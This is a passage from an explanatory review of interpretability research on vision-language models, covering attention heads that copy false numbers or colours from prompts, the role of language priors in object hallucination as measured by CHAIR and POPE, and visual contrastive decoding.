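The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so general damage to those layers doesn't explain the result. The models also counted about as well as before, or better, when the prompt contained no false number.

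Removing the heads stopped the false count more often than it produced the true one. The share of Qwen2-VL's descriptions with the false count fell 53 points, but the share with the true count rose only 33. The other 20 points went to descriptions with a different number or none. Removing three heads corrected 67% of Qwen2-VL's false counts, but removing ten corrected only 3%. Rudman and colleagues attribute this drop to interference with text generation in general.

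At the chosen sizes, the side effects were small. Scores changed by less than 2 points on MM-Vet, a test of varied visual skills, and barely changed on a standard test of object hallucination. The researchers also asked the models to repeat a true sentence if the picture contained a certain object. LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro did this as well as before, and Qwen2-VL's score fell from 100% to 96%. The models could therefore still copy text without these heads.

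### What can a head in the first layer do?

The most influential head in each model is in the first layer. That layer contains seven of the top ten heads in LLaVA-OneVision and five in Qwen2-VL. In Janus-Pro, three of the top ten are in the first two layers. The others are spread over the middle of the network, up to the eighteenth layer.

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but the same underlying language model, Qwen2. The same two heads are the most influential in both, and five of the top ten are shared. Two random sets of ten from the 784 heads in each model would usually have none in common. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the heads come from the language model and not from training on images, which is the most natural explanation. Looking for the same heads in Qwen2 itself, with a written description instead of a picture, would test this directly.

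A head in the first layer probably doesn't weigh the prompt against the picture, since no earlier layer of the language model has processed either. In *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conflicts between image and text in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and found a signal only in its intermediate layers, so the first-layer heads probably act before the model has registered any conflict.

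These heads may do something simpler, such as making the number readable for later layers. Removing them would then be like smudging the "4" in the prompt. The model would have to rely mostly on the picture, and the false count would disappear even if these heads play no part in choosing between the sources. The sentence-repeating test doesn't rule this out, because its sentences contained no numbers. A better test would be to remove the heads and ask the model which number the prompt mentions.

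The heads' attention patterns are also inconclusive, as Rudman and colleagues note. LLaVA-OneVision's top head attends almost entirely to nearby text, while the same head in Qwen2-VL divides its attention between text and image. Janus-Pro's top head attends almost entirely to the image, which is unexpected if it copies from the prompt.

The choice of replacement value, μ, adds another uncertainty. A picture takes up several hundred positions and the prompt only a few, so μ is mostly an average over image positions. Putting μ at the position of the "4" removes information about the number but may also add information from the picture. Repeating the experiment with zeros instead of μ would show whether this matters.

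### From counts to colours

Rudman and colleagues also tested whether the heads handle more than numbers. They removed the same heads, without a new search, and gave the models prompts with false colours, such as "Describe the purple banana". They took the pictures from Visual CounterFact and chose false colours one to three steps from the true one on a colour wheel. For a red object, these are orange, yellow and green.

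| | Names the false colour (%) | Names the true colour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.0 → 4.8 | 1.0 → 79.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 79.7 → 20.3 | 20.3 → 70.1 |
| Janus-Pro | 85.2 → 44.6 | 14.8 → 45.1 |

The remaining answers named no colour, and the paper counts those as successes too. The effect clearly extends beyond numbers, though much less so in Janus-Pro.

It is less clear whether this brings the model back to the image. The pictures seem to be the unaltered ones, since the paper's example is a yellow banana that the prompt calls purple. In that case the picture and the language prior both favour "yellow", so a model that stopped following the prompt could answer correctly without using the picture. A picture of a blue strawberry that the prompt calls green would help show which one the model relies on, because the prior favours "red".

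The method has also failed on one kind of prompt. *Anchored, Not Graded* applied it to a task in which models estimate the slant of a surface and their estimates cluster around example values in the prompt. Removing any one of the 784 heads in Qwen2-VL-7B, or any one of the 576 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, didn't substantially reduce this clustering, although removing a single head had often eliminated false counts in Qwen2-VL-7B. The results may differ because the model could count the objects in Rudman and colleagues' pictures, whereas the language model can't reliably read slant from the image tokens and so has no better estimate to use when the prompt's number is weakened. The slant study didn't test removing several heads together.

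### Copying takes different forms

An answer can copy the prompt's claim, its wording or both. Suppose the prompt is "Describe the 3 cats" and the picture shows two. "There are 3 cats" copies both the false count and the digit format, while "There are three cats" copies only the false count. "There are 2 cats" copies only the digit format, and "There are two cats" copies neither.

Before the ablation, when the models used a digit in answering a false prompt, they nearly always gave the false count. Janus-Pro used a digit in 44.0% of its answers, and in 43.5% of all its answers that digit was the false count. After the ablation, digits appeared in only 2.8% of Janus-Pro's answers, 4.5% of Qwen2-VL's and 0.5% of LLaVA-OneVision's.

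The models differ more clearly on the colour prompts. Some answers kept the prompt's phrasing, as in "The yellow banana", with either the true or the false colour. Their share fell from 93.6% to 36.7% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 92.4% to 65.3% in Janus-Pro. In Qwen2-VL it rose from 40.2% to 54.0%, although the model gave the false colour less often. Rudman and colleagues conclude that Qwen2-VL copies the prompt's format more when it corrects a false claim. That holds for colours but not for false counts, where the model's use of digits fell.

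When the prompt gave the right number, removing the heads lowered the probability that LLaVA-OneVision gave to the true count written as a word, its usual format, by 18%. In Qwen2-VL, that probability fell by 32.6%, while the probability of the true count as a digit rose by 13.6%. The heads therefore seem to carry true numbers as well as false ones, and removing them discards useful information when the user is right.

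All three models attended more to the image after the ablation. The largest increase at any layer was 12 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision, 5 in Qwen2-VL and 4 in Janus-Pro. Only LLaVA-OneVision also got noticeably better at plain counting, so the ablation may improve its use of the image as well as suppress the prompt.

### Heads that respond to the instruction

A request to describe four waterlilies leaves unclear whether the model should follow the prompt or the image. Hua and colleagues removed this ambiguity by asking either what is in the picture or what is in its mismatched caption. They first checked whether their four models represented the two sources separately. After the early layers, linear probes could recover both the pictured object and the captioned one. Other probes could detect whether the two matched, with accuracy approaching 100% in the final layers.

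The source that dominated the model's internal vectors varied. Hua and colleagues sorted these vectors into as many clusters as there were object classes, then measured whether the clusters matched the pictures' labels or the captions' labels. On small CIFAR-100 pictures, Qwen2.5-VL's vectors clustered by caption even when the question was about the picture, and the model usually answered such questions wrongly. On the larger photographs of Pascal VOC, they clustered by whichever source the question named. Across all models, datasets and questions, the clustering at the last layer correlated with accuracy at 0.94. A strong correlation is expected at that layer because its vector almost directly determines the answer.

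To find heads that affect the choice, they multiplied each head's output at the last token of the prompt by a number α between −10 and 10. An α of 1 leaves the output unchanged, 0 removes it, and a negative value reverses its contribution. They tested Qwen2.5-VL on 100 mismatched pairs from Pascal VOC, using both questions, and found two kinds of head.

- **Router heads** favour whichever source the question names. Increasing α makes answers to both questions more accurate, and lowering it pushes the model towards choosing a source at random.
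- **Promotion heads** always favour the same source. Increasing α for an image promotion head helps when the question is about the picture and hurts when it is about the caption. Caption promotion heads do the reverse.

The table gives accuracy (%) when they amplified one head of each kind tenfold.

| Head amplified | Pascal VOC, picture | Pascal VOC, caption | CIFAR-10, picture | CIFAR-10, caption |
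|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| Router (layer 11) | 95.2 | 92.3 | 44.5 | 98.1 |
| Image promotion (layer 19) | 96.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 90.5 |
| Caption promotion (layer 13) | 73.5 | 96.3 | 24.8 | 99.3 |

The heads had similar effects on datasets that weren't used to select them. The router head failed in one case, lowering accuracy on captions about bird colours from 78.1% to 73.2%. No single head determines the outcome, since more than half of the answers about CIFAR-10 pictures stayed wrong whichever head the researchers amplified. Amplifying a head tenfold also pushes it far outside its normal range, so the results don't show what the head does in an ordinary run.

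Like the routing heads that Lietzow and colleagues found for stored knowledge, router heads respond to what the question asks for. Nobody has tested whether they are the same heads, though both research teams worked on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### One dataset, two opposite models

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* introduces CLEVR-CONFLICT, a controlled set of images paired with statements that contradict them. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 80.7% for Qwen2.5-VL. The logit lens, applied to both models on this dataset, showed that LLaVA's answer took the lead in the middle of the network, whereas Qwen's leading answer flipped sharply in a late layer.

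Replacing MLP output flipped far more of Qwen's text-following answers than LLaVA's. The same work attributes this gap to architecture, with the mechanism concentrated in one model and distributed in the other. But the two flip rates cover very different groups of answers. Qwen followed the text in at most about 20% of cases, perhaps often by a narrow margin, while LLaVA followed it in up to 90%, probably often by a wide margin.

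In further tests, the MLP blocks were necessary but not sufficient for the model to give the text's answer. They strengthened that answer only when the prompt contained conflicting text.

The researchers add a fixed vector to the model's activations, which can push answers towards the image or the text without retraining. Like other steering vectors, it doesn't show which heads carry a false statement from the prompt into the answer.

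### False premises lead to later heads

The search that most directly challenges the early location comes from Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*. They studied questions that presuppose something false, such as an object that isn't in the picture, in five models from the Qwen-VL, LLaVA and InternVL families. For each picture they ran one question with the false premise and one without. They then copied each head's activation from the neutral run into the other and measured the change in

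L = log P(false answer) − log P(true answer).

If L is 1.2 in the run with the false premise and 0.9 after the copy, the head was adding 0.3 to L in favour of the false answer. Jiang and colleagues call such heads driving heads, and they call heads whose replacement raises L resisting heads.

The driving and resisting heads both lie mainly in the middle-to-deep layers. On average, the driving effects added up to 1.51 times the resisting effects. They were also spread more widely, as the top five heads made up 14% of the driving total and 27% of the resisting total.

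Removing 30 to 64 driving heads, by setting their outputs to zero, reduced the share of answers that followed the false premise in all five models. The share fell from 30.5% to 25.9% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 69.0% to 42.9% in InternVL3-8B. Removing resisting heads raised the share, and removing random heads changed it little. The driving heads were identified using examples about objects, but removing them also made the models less likely to follow false premises about attributes and relations, so they seem to carry false premises in general.

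These reductions are smaller than the 41 to 54 points that Rudman and colleagues achieved with at most ten heads. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a number may depend on fewer heads than a premise expressed in several words. The two groups also disagree about how to ablate heads. Jiang and colleagues set activations to zero because replacing them with averages produced unstable text.

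### Does the task or the method explain the depth?

A prompt claim and a stored fact reach the model in different ways, so there is good reason to expect the heads that carry them to sit at different depths. The "4" in a prompt is available from the first layer, but before the model can use the stored fact "red", it has to identify a strawberry, retrieve the color and work out that the question calls for it. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) also reports patching results in which text representations dominate the early and middle layers, as this explanation predicts.

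But the experiments differ in more than the type of conflict.

| Study | Conflict | Where the intervention acts | Where the heads are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudman and colleagues | False count in the prompt | Every token position | First layer, then middle layers |
| Hua and colleagues | False caption | Last token | Layers 11, 13 and 19 in Qwen2.5-VL |
| Jiang and colleagues | False premise in the question | Heads patched from a neutral run | Middle to deep layers |
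| Lietzow and colleagues | Stored knowledge | Last token | Mostly the second half |

An intervention at the last token leaves the position of the "4" unchanged, so it can't detect a first-layer head that acts there. Ablation at every position tends to pick out such heads, because a change in the first layer passes through all the later ones. The patching results of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also depended heavily on position.

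The study by Hua and colleagues comes closest to separating the two explanations. It used the same type of conflict as the waterlily experiment but intervened at the same point as the work on stored knowledge, and it found heads in the middle of the network. If the type of conflict alone determined the depth, these heads should have been in the first layer. Jiang and colleagues also found later heads for a prompt conflict. However, none of their five models was among the three that Rudman and colleagues tested, so differences between models could also affect the depth.

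The studies also differ in how they measured success. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores of two one-word answers before the model had generated anything, and Ortu and colleagues built their prompts to produce specific, predictable words. Rudman and colleagues let the model write up to 75 tokens and counted the first number as its answer. A free description gives the prompt's wording more chances to influence the answer, so it may reveal heads that comparing two words would miss.

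The results are compatible if early heads make the claim available and later heads influence whether it reaches the answer. Results from LLaVA-OneVision offer some support for this. Removing its first-layer heads stops most false counts, and *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) steers the same model's choice between image and text at layer 22. But these results come from different prompts. A proper test would give one model both a false prompt and a question about stored knowledge, and remove the same heads at every position, then only at the last token. If the first-layer heads mattered only for the false prompt, the difference in depth would come from the task.

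## How much object hallucination comes from language priors?

Object hallucination means naming or affirming an object that isn't in the image. It happens even with ordinary photographs and neutral questions, whereas in most of the experiments on attention heads, researchers planted a conflict, for example by recolouring a strawberry or putting a false number in the prompt. A model may describe a dining table correctly and then add a fork that isn't there. The usual explanation is that the fork came from the language prior, because tables often have forks on them. If that is right, many object hallucinations are knowledge conflicts that nobody planted, and the heads that resolve such conflicts should affect hallucination too.

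### Two ways to count invented objects

CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), compares the objects named in a caption with those that annotators marked in the picture. It has two versions:

CHAIR_i = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned,

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one invented object / all captions.

Suppose one caption mentions a table, a chair, a cup and a fork, and all but the fork are in the image. A second caption mentions a dog and a ball, and both are in its image. CHAIR_i is 1/6, or 17%, and CHAIR_s is 1/2, or 50%.

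*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which uses questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the picture, and half are about absent objects chosen in one of three ways. The random split uses any absent object, the popular split uses absent objects that are common in the whole dataset, and the adversarial split uses absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. For a picture of a dining table with no fork, these might be a surfboard, a car and a fork, respectively.

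Most papers report accuracy, but the number that measures hallucination is the false-yes rate, the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers with "yes". It follows from two other published figures. Recall *R* is the share of real objects the model affirms, and precision *P* is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. Because the two halves are equal in size,

false-yes rate = *R*(1 − *P*) / *P*.

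The table applies this formula to the scores that Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, report for three unmodified models.

| Model | False yes, random (%) | False yes, popular (%) | False yes, adversarial (%) | Real objects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14 | 18 | 35 | 9 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 21 | 32 | 39 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 22 |

Averaged over the three splits, Qwen2.5-VL is only about 3 points more accurate than LLaVA-1.5 (87.4% against 84.2%), but the two models make different errors. Qwen2.5-VL rarely reports objects that aren't in the image, and most of its errors are real objects that it misses. LLaVA-1.5 mostly makes the opposite error, reporting objects that are absent. Neither accuracy nor F1, which combines precision and recall, is enough to judge a model on its own, since a model that always answered "yes" would get 50%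 accuracy and an F1 score of 67%.

Some of POPE's labels are also wrong. Neuhaus and Hein relabelled its images in *RePOPE* (2025) and found that the errors were unevenly spread and that correcting them changed the ranking of models. Label errors can have a large effect, as Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) found in a test of attributes in *When Visual Signals Mislead*. They checked 20 cases in which a model was marked wrong for calling an object steel, and 18 of the objects did look metallic. Removing the doubtful cases cut the error rate for "steel" from 45.5% to 4.5%. Label errors matter more as scores rise, and InternVL-3.5-4B, a small open model, already gets 93.3% on POPE's random split.

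CHAIR has different weaknesses. It recognises only a fixed list of object categories, so it doesn't count invented objects outside that list. A model can also improve its CHAIR_s just by writing shorter captions.

### The evidence for language priors

Li, Du and colleagues found that about half of the objects that models hallucinated were among the ten most common in the dataset, and more than half were among the ten that most often appear with the objects in the picture. This alone is weak evidence that language priors are responsible, because common objects are also mentioned more in general. The POPE benchmark is a better test because each of its splits has the same number of questions about absent objects. Compared with questions about random absent objects, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answers yes 4 percentage points more often when the absent objects are common, and 21 points more often when they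 usually appear with the pictured objects.

The second effect is much larger, but it isn't purely a language prior, if that means the answer a model would give without the image. The model has to detect a table in the image before the table can make it more likely to report a fork. The association between the two could come from the language model's training text or the vision encoder's training images. Objects that often appear alongside those in the image are also more likely to be present but unlabelled, or to resemble something that is present. The 4-point effect of frequency is closer to a language prior in this sense, though for MiniGPT-4 it is about 11 points.

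The other main argument is based on caption length. Zhou, Cui and colleagues found in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) that invented objects tend to appear late in a description. One explanation is that each new word adds to the text the model can draw on, while the picture stays the same. *Watch Closely* (2025) cites work by Yue and colleagues in which the proportion of image information fell as the model generated more text. It adds that one invented object can lead to others. For example, a model that has mentioned a fork may then mention a knife.

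Longer captions are more likely to contain an invented object partly because they mention more objects. If every object mentioned has a 5% chance of being invented, wherever it appears in the caption, a caption with *n* objects has a probability of 1 − 0.95^*n* of containing at least one invention, which is 19% for 4 objects and 46% for 12. CHAIR_s would more than double even though the model relied on the picture just as much throughout. CHAIR_i would stay at 5%, so a rise in CHAIR_i is better evidence that the model relies more on language priors as the caption gets longer. But CHAIR_i could also rise because people and models tend to describe large, obvious objects first and smaller ones, which are harder to see, later.

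### Heads that behave like the base language model

Of three studies that look for the source of hallucination inside the model, *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution and Intervention* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct support for language priors. In its measurements, attention heads contributed more than MLP blocks to the probability of hallucinated words. The responsible heads, mostly in the middle and deeper layers, attended heavily to text. Some had changed slowly during training on images and still had attention patterns like those of the original language model.

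Reducing these heads' reliance on text lowered the hallucination rate in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions by a factor of up to 1.7, more than existing methods did, which shows that the heads contribute to hallucination. Their resemblance to the base model is weaker evidence, since a head that handles grammar would also attend to text and would probably change little.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started from the opposite end in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*. They ran the model on the same text with and without the image and measured how far each head's output moved:

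divergence = distance between (output with image and text) and (output with text only).

A few attention heads were much more sensitive to the image than the rest. When the model produced a hallucinated word, these heads' outputs tended to depend less on the image, and strengthening them reduced hallucination. High sensitivity shows that the image affects a head's output, but not that the head represents the image correctly.

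Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied the logit lens to the image tokens. Real objects got higher probabilities there than invented ones. The group then removed the direction *e* that represents an invented object from each image token's vector *v*:

*v*′ = *v* − [(*v* · *e*) / (*e* · *e*)] *e*.

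Removing the part of an image token's vector *v* that lies along an invented object's direction *e* reduced hallucinated objects by up to 25.7% on a set of everyday photographs. For example, if *v* is (3, 4) and *e* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). In the cases where this removed an invented object from the caption, some trace of the object was already in the image tokens, so the model didn't add it only while writing the caption. The trace could come from the encoder or from the language model's own processing of the image tokens.

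### Why do conflict heads have no effect on POPE?

Two groups changed the attention heads that resolve knowledge conflicts, and both found little change in POPE scores. This suggests that object hallucination is not an ordinary knowledge conflict.

| Model | Heads changed | POPE accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Image heads | 84 | 84 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Image heads | 87 | 87 |
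| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Copying heads | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Copying heads | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Copying heads | 86.3 | 87.3 |

The first two rows come from Ortu and colleagues, who stopped the 20 heads that most favoured the pictured answer from attending to the image. Accuracy fell to 50% when they removed the entire image, so the 1,000 questions depended on the picture. The other rows come from *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, in which Rudman and colleagues removed the heads that copy false numbers from the prompt.

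Neither group tested the heads most relevant to this question. In this check, Ortu and colleagues did not alter the "prior heads", which favour the typical answer. Weakening those heads should reduce hallucination if language priors cause it. Rudman and colleagues removed heads that carry claims made in the prompt. They expected no effect because "Is there a fork in the image?" contains no claim.

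The difference in answer format is another obstacle. Ortu and colleagues chose heads whose output favored one word over another, such as "sun" over "moon", but the answer to a POPE question is "yes" or "no". A head could reliably promote "sun" without contributing to "yes" or "no".

Conflicts over an object's color and conflicts over whether an object is present may also involve different mechanisms. If an image shows a blue strawberry, an attention head can carry "blue" to the answer, where it competes with "red". An image of a table without a fork has no visual feature that represents "no fork", so the model has to infer the absence from not detecting a fork. Heads that carry visible alternatives may play no part in that inference.

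Coarse scoring could also hide a small effect. Accuracy doesn't change if a model gives fewer false yeses but misses more real objects by the same number. The scores in the last three rows are all consistent with a sample of 300 questions. If that was the sample size, a one-point change is only three answers.

But POPE is sensitive enough to detect changes inside a model. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used POPE's adversarial questions to search for the components responsible for hallucination. In five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they added noise to the image tokens, then restored one attention or MLP block at a time from the normal run. For questions about absent objects, they compared the effects when the model had answered correctly with the effects when it had wrongly said "yes".

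The blocks that had a larger effect in the hallucinated cases were mostly in the early layers and at the two ends of the network. Scaling down their outputs cut false yeses by 40% in LLaVA-v1.6 and by 76% in Llama-3.2-Vision, with the other three models in between. Scaling down random blocks didn't help in the three models where the group tried it. LLaVA's 40% drop was from 5.0% to 3.0%, or about four answers, because only half of the test's 400 questions were about absent objects.

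Some of the improvement may come from a general shift towards "no". When half the questions are about real objects, Llama's 14-point fall in false yeses should raise accuracy by 7 points if the model missed no more real objects than before. Liu and colleagues instead describe accuracy losses of up to 2 points across the models. In any model whose accuracy didn't rise, missed objects must have increased at least as much as false yeses fell. When they tried a separate steering method on InternVL3-8B, false yeses fell by 11 points and accuracy fell by 1, which implies that the share of real objects the model missed rose by 13 points.

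Their patching results also complicate the language-prior explanation. In the hallucinated cases, restoring the blocks that normally support correct answers pushed the model towards the false "yes". They interpret this as language bias taking over those blocks. But the restored activations came from a run with the real picture, while the comparison run had only noise. So something about the picture was promoting the false answer, perhaps a misread shape or a table that suggested a fork.

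### Errors that begin with the image

Xu and colleagues argue that many hallucinations start in the vision encoder, especially when the answer is a single word and there is little text to mislead the model. To test this, they changed the visual input to LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured its average POPE accuracy.

| Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2 |
| Noise added to the image | 73.9 |
| Image reduced to 112 × 112 pixels | 75.1 |
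| Weaker encoder | 82.2 |
| Stronger encoder | 86.4 |

The first two changes don't favour either explanation. Under the additive rule, weaker image evidence leaves more of the decision to the prior, so blurring a picture should increase errors even if the prior causes them. The stronger encoder is more informative because it removed 2.2 of the 15.8 points of error, about one mistake in seven. A better encoder might remove more, but this one also needs its own connection to the language model, so some of the gain may not come from better vision.

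Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to tell good examples from bad ones. Accuracy rose to 84.9% when the bad examples were invented captions, and to 88.1% when they were pictures altered slightly to make the model hallucinate. They take the larger gain as confirmation that the cause is visual. However, training on altered pictures could help even if the cause is not visual, by teaching the model to give image evidence more weight.

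*NoLan* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same model. On questions where LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated, its vision encoder alone could usually detect whether the object was present. This suggests that the hallucinations come from the language model, in line with other evidence that VLMs often fail to use what their encoders capture. But the test used the random split, where the absent object is likely to be out of place in the scene, such as a surfboard in a dining room. The encoder may be less reliable when the absent object would fit the scene, such as a fork.

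### Can anyone put a number on it?

Two other studies from 2026 try to separate the causes more directly. Zhang, Zhan and Wang tested attributes instead of objects. They collected 10,791 answers from three open models to questions such as "Is the jacket leather?", where the right answer was always no. For each question, they calculated the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", once with the real picture and once with a plain grey one. The grey-image score, their measure of the language prior, barely predicted which questions a model got wrong (correlations of 0.07 to 0.18).

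The real-image score predicted errors far better (0.76 to 0.84), but that is true almost by definition, because the model answers "yes" whenever this score is positive. The grey image may also underestimate the prior, because a model asked whether a jacket is leather can reasonably answer "no" when the image shows no jacket. Priors did matter for colours, where words with a higher grey-image score had more false yeses (a correlation of 0.42 across 49 colour words), but there was no such relationship for materials.

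These results fit one of Liu and colleagues' findings. Scaling down the blocks they had identified using object questions also reduced false claims about relations between objects in three of the five models, by 36% to 47%, but it reduced false claims about attributes in only two, by 17% and 23%. Mistakes about what something is made of may therefore depend more on poor use of visual detail than mistakes about what is present do.

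Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, varied both how easy an object was to find and what the text said about it, within the same scene. They generated 124 scenes, each with an unusual object, and edited a typical object out of each. Models were less likely to deny that the unusual object was there when the picture was cropped around it, so part of that error came from difficulty in finding it. They denied it more often when told, with increasing certainty, that it wasn't there. In the InternVL2.5 family, cropping lowered the error rate by roughly the same amount however certain the claim was, which suggests that the two causes are largely separate.

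Wang and colleagues, however, use "prior" to mean a statement in the prompt, so their robustness score measures resistance to prompt claims. GPT-5.2 scored 84.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 81.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 91.5, compared with 21.8 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The results for objects edited out of the images are more relevant to hallucination. The published precision and recall imply that LLaVA-1.5-7B reported about 62% of these objects as present and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about 2%, averaged over four prompt wordings, three of which included a claim about the object.

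Training captions may explain part of the difference between models. *Watch Closely* lists overly detailed annotations among the causes of hallucination. If a caption mentions a fork too small for the encoder to resolve, the model learns to mention forks without visual evidence. LLaVA's original training data carried this risk because a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote it from captions and object positions. This cause doesn't clearly support either side of the debate, since the language model learns to guess details that the encoder couldn't resolve during training.

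None of these studies measures what share of object hallucinations each cause accounts for. For LLaVA-1.5, the effect of object frequency on POPE suggests that priors in the strict sense add a few points to the false-yes rate. The effect of co-occurrence is several times larger, but it reflects both expectation and vision. For Qwen2.5-VL, the two effects together come to about 4 points, while the model misses more than a fifth of the objects that are present. Suppressing language priors would do little to reduce these misses, and could increase them if it also made the model more likely to say "no".

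## Does contrastive decoding make models follow the image?

A language prior can lead a model to report a fork that isn't there. Contrastive decoding is one remedy. As the model writes, it estimates which words the model would favour without a clear view of the picture and lowers their scores, with no retraining. The idea comes from text-only models, where researchers subtracted a weaker model's scores from a stronger model's. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to images. Its method, VCD, uses the same model for both sets of scores but degrades the picture for the second set.

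### Subtracting the scores from a noisy picture

For each new word, VCD runs the model on the picture *v* and on a copy *v*′ covered in random noise. Both runs receive the same question and the same words written so far. The score of a candidate word *w* is

score(*w*) = (1 + α) × logit(*w* | *v*) − α × logit(*w* | *v*′).

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding. Leng and colleagues mostly used α = 1, which doubles the normal score and subtracts the noisy one.

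According to *MAD* (2026), contrastive decoding should help because a word that depends on the image loses much of its score when the image is degraded, while a word that comes from the prior keeps a similar score. When Leng and colleagues added noise to a picture of a black banana among other fruit, the probability of "black" fell and the model increasingly favoured "yellow" and "green".

Subtraction can also promote nonsense, because an implausible word may have a low score in the normal run and an even lower one in the noisy run. VCD therefore keeps only words that satisfy

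P(*w* | *v*) ≥ β × P(best word | *v*).

At the usual setting of β = 0.1, the adaptive plausibility constraint keeps only words with at least a tenth of the most likely word's probability, so their logits must be within about 2.3 of the highest logit. This filter uses only the normal run, so it would work just as well without any contrast.

### One answer gained and one lost

Suppose a model sees one picture of a blue banana and another of a yellow banana surrounded by green leaves. The table shows invented logits for two candidate answers about each banana's colour, with α = 1.

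| Picture and answer | Normal run | Noisy run | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue banana, "yellow" | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2 × 3.0 − 2.8 = 3.2 |
| Blue banana, "blue" | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2 × 2.6 − 1.0 = 4.2 |
| Yellow banana, "yellow" | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2 × 5.0 − 4.8 = 5.2 |
| Yellow banana, "green" | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2 × 4.0 − 2.0 = 6.0 |

VCD corrects the answer about the blue banana. "Yellow" scores almost as well without a clear picture, so the subtraction lowers its score more than it lowers the score of "blue". But the subtraction also makes "yellow" lose to "green" when the banana really is yellow, because VCD penalises support from the prior whether or not the answer is right. The filter doesn't prevent this mistake, because "green" has 37% of the probability of "yellow" in the normal run, well above the 10% needed to pass.

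Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, state the condition for success. Let Δ be the amount by which a word's logit falls from the normal run to the noisy one. The contrast changes the lead of answer A over answer B by

α(Δ_A − Δ_B).

Contrastive decoding therefore helps the right answer only if noise lowers that answer's score more than the competing answer's. For the blue banana, Δ is 1.6 for "blue" and 0.2 for "yellow", so "blue" goes from trailing by 0.4 to leading by 1.0. For the yellow banana, Δ is 0.2 for "yellow" and 2.0 for "green", so "yellow" goes from leading by 1.0 to trailing by 0.8.

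The additive rule from Barua and colleagues clarifies what the subtraction does to the prior. Without a caption, the log-odds between two answers are e_V + π₀, the image evidence plus the prior. If the noise destroys all the image evidence, the noisy run gives π₀ alone, and the contrastive log-odds are

(1 + α)(e_V + π₀) − απ₀ = (1 + α)e_V + π₀.

Under these assumptions, VCD leaves the prior unchanged and multiplies the image evidence by 1 + α. With α = 1, the image evidence overturns the prior's answer only if it is more than half as strong as the prior. For the blue banana, the image evidence favours "blue" by 1.4, which doubles to 2.8 and exceeds the prior's preference of 1.8 for "yellow". For the yellow banana, the model had misread the image as favouring "green" by 1.8, and only the prior kept its answer right. VCD made the model follow that misreading more closely.

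### Other ways to weaken the second run

Later methods keep the subtraction but change what they subtract.

| Method | Source of the subtracted scores | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | A noisy image | A second pass for each word |
| M3ID | No image | A second pass for each word |
| Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) | The same image with a misleading instruction | A second pass for each word |
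| Self-introspective decoding (SID) | Only the image tokens that receive the least attention in an early layer | The later layers again, with fewer tokens |
| AvisC | Only the image tokens that receive unusually high attention | A second pass for each word |
| Layer contrast | An earlier layer of the normal run | Very little |

*Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) introduced M3ID, which measures the language prior most directly because its second run has no image. The two runs can share a batch, which saves time but needs more memory. ICD instead gives both runs the full image and changes the instruction in one of them. One instruction in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) describes the model as a "confused object detector" with only a fuzzy impression of the picture. The method works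 only if the changed instruction makes the model use the image less.

Contrasting layers needs no second run, because the logit lens can turn an earlier layer's vector into scores during the normal run. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) includes DeCo and ConVis. DeCo also uses earlier layers, but it adds their information to the final scores instead of subtracting it. ConVis gives the model's caption to an image generator and compares the model's predictions on the original and generated pictures. If the caption mentions a fork that isn't in the original picture, the generated one should contain a fork, which helps expose the mistake. HALC compares different crops of the same picture, according to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024).

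These methods need the model's scores, so researchers have tested them mainly on open models. They also run a second full pass for each word, which roughly doubles the computation needed to generate an answer.

### What the original gains hid

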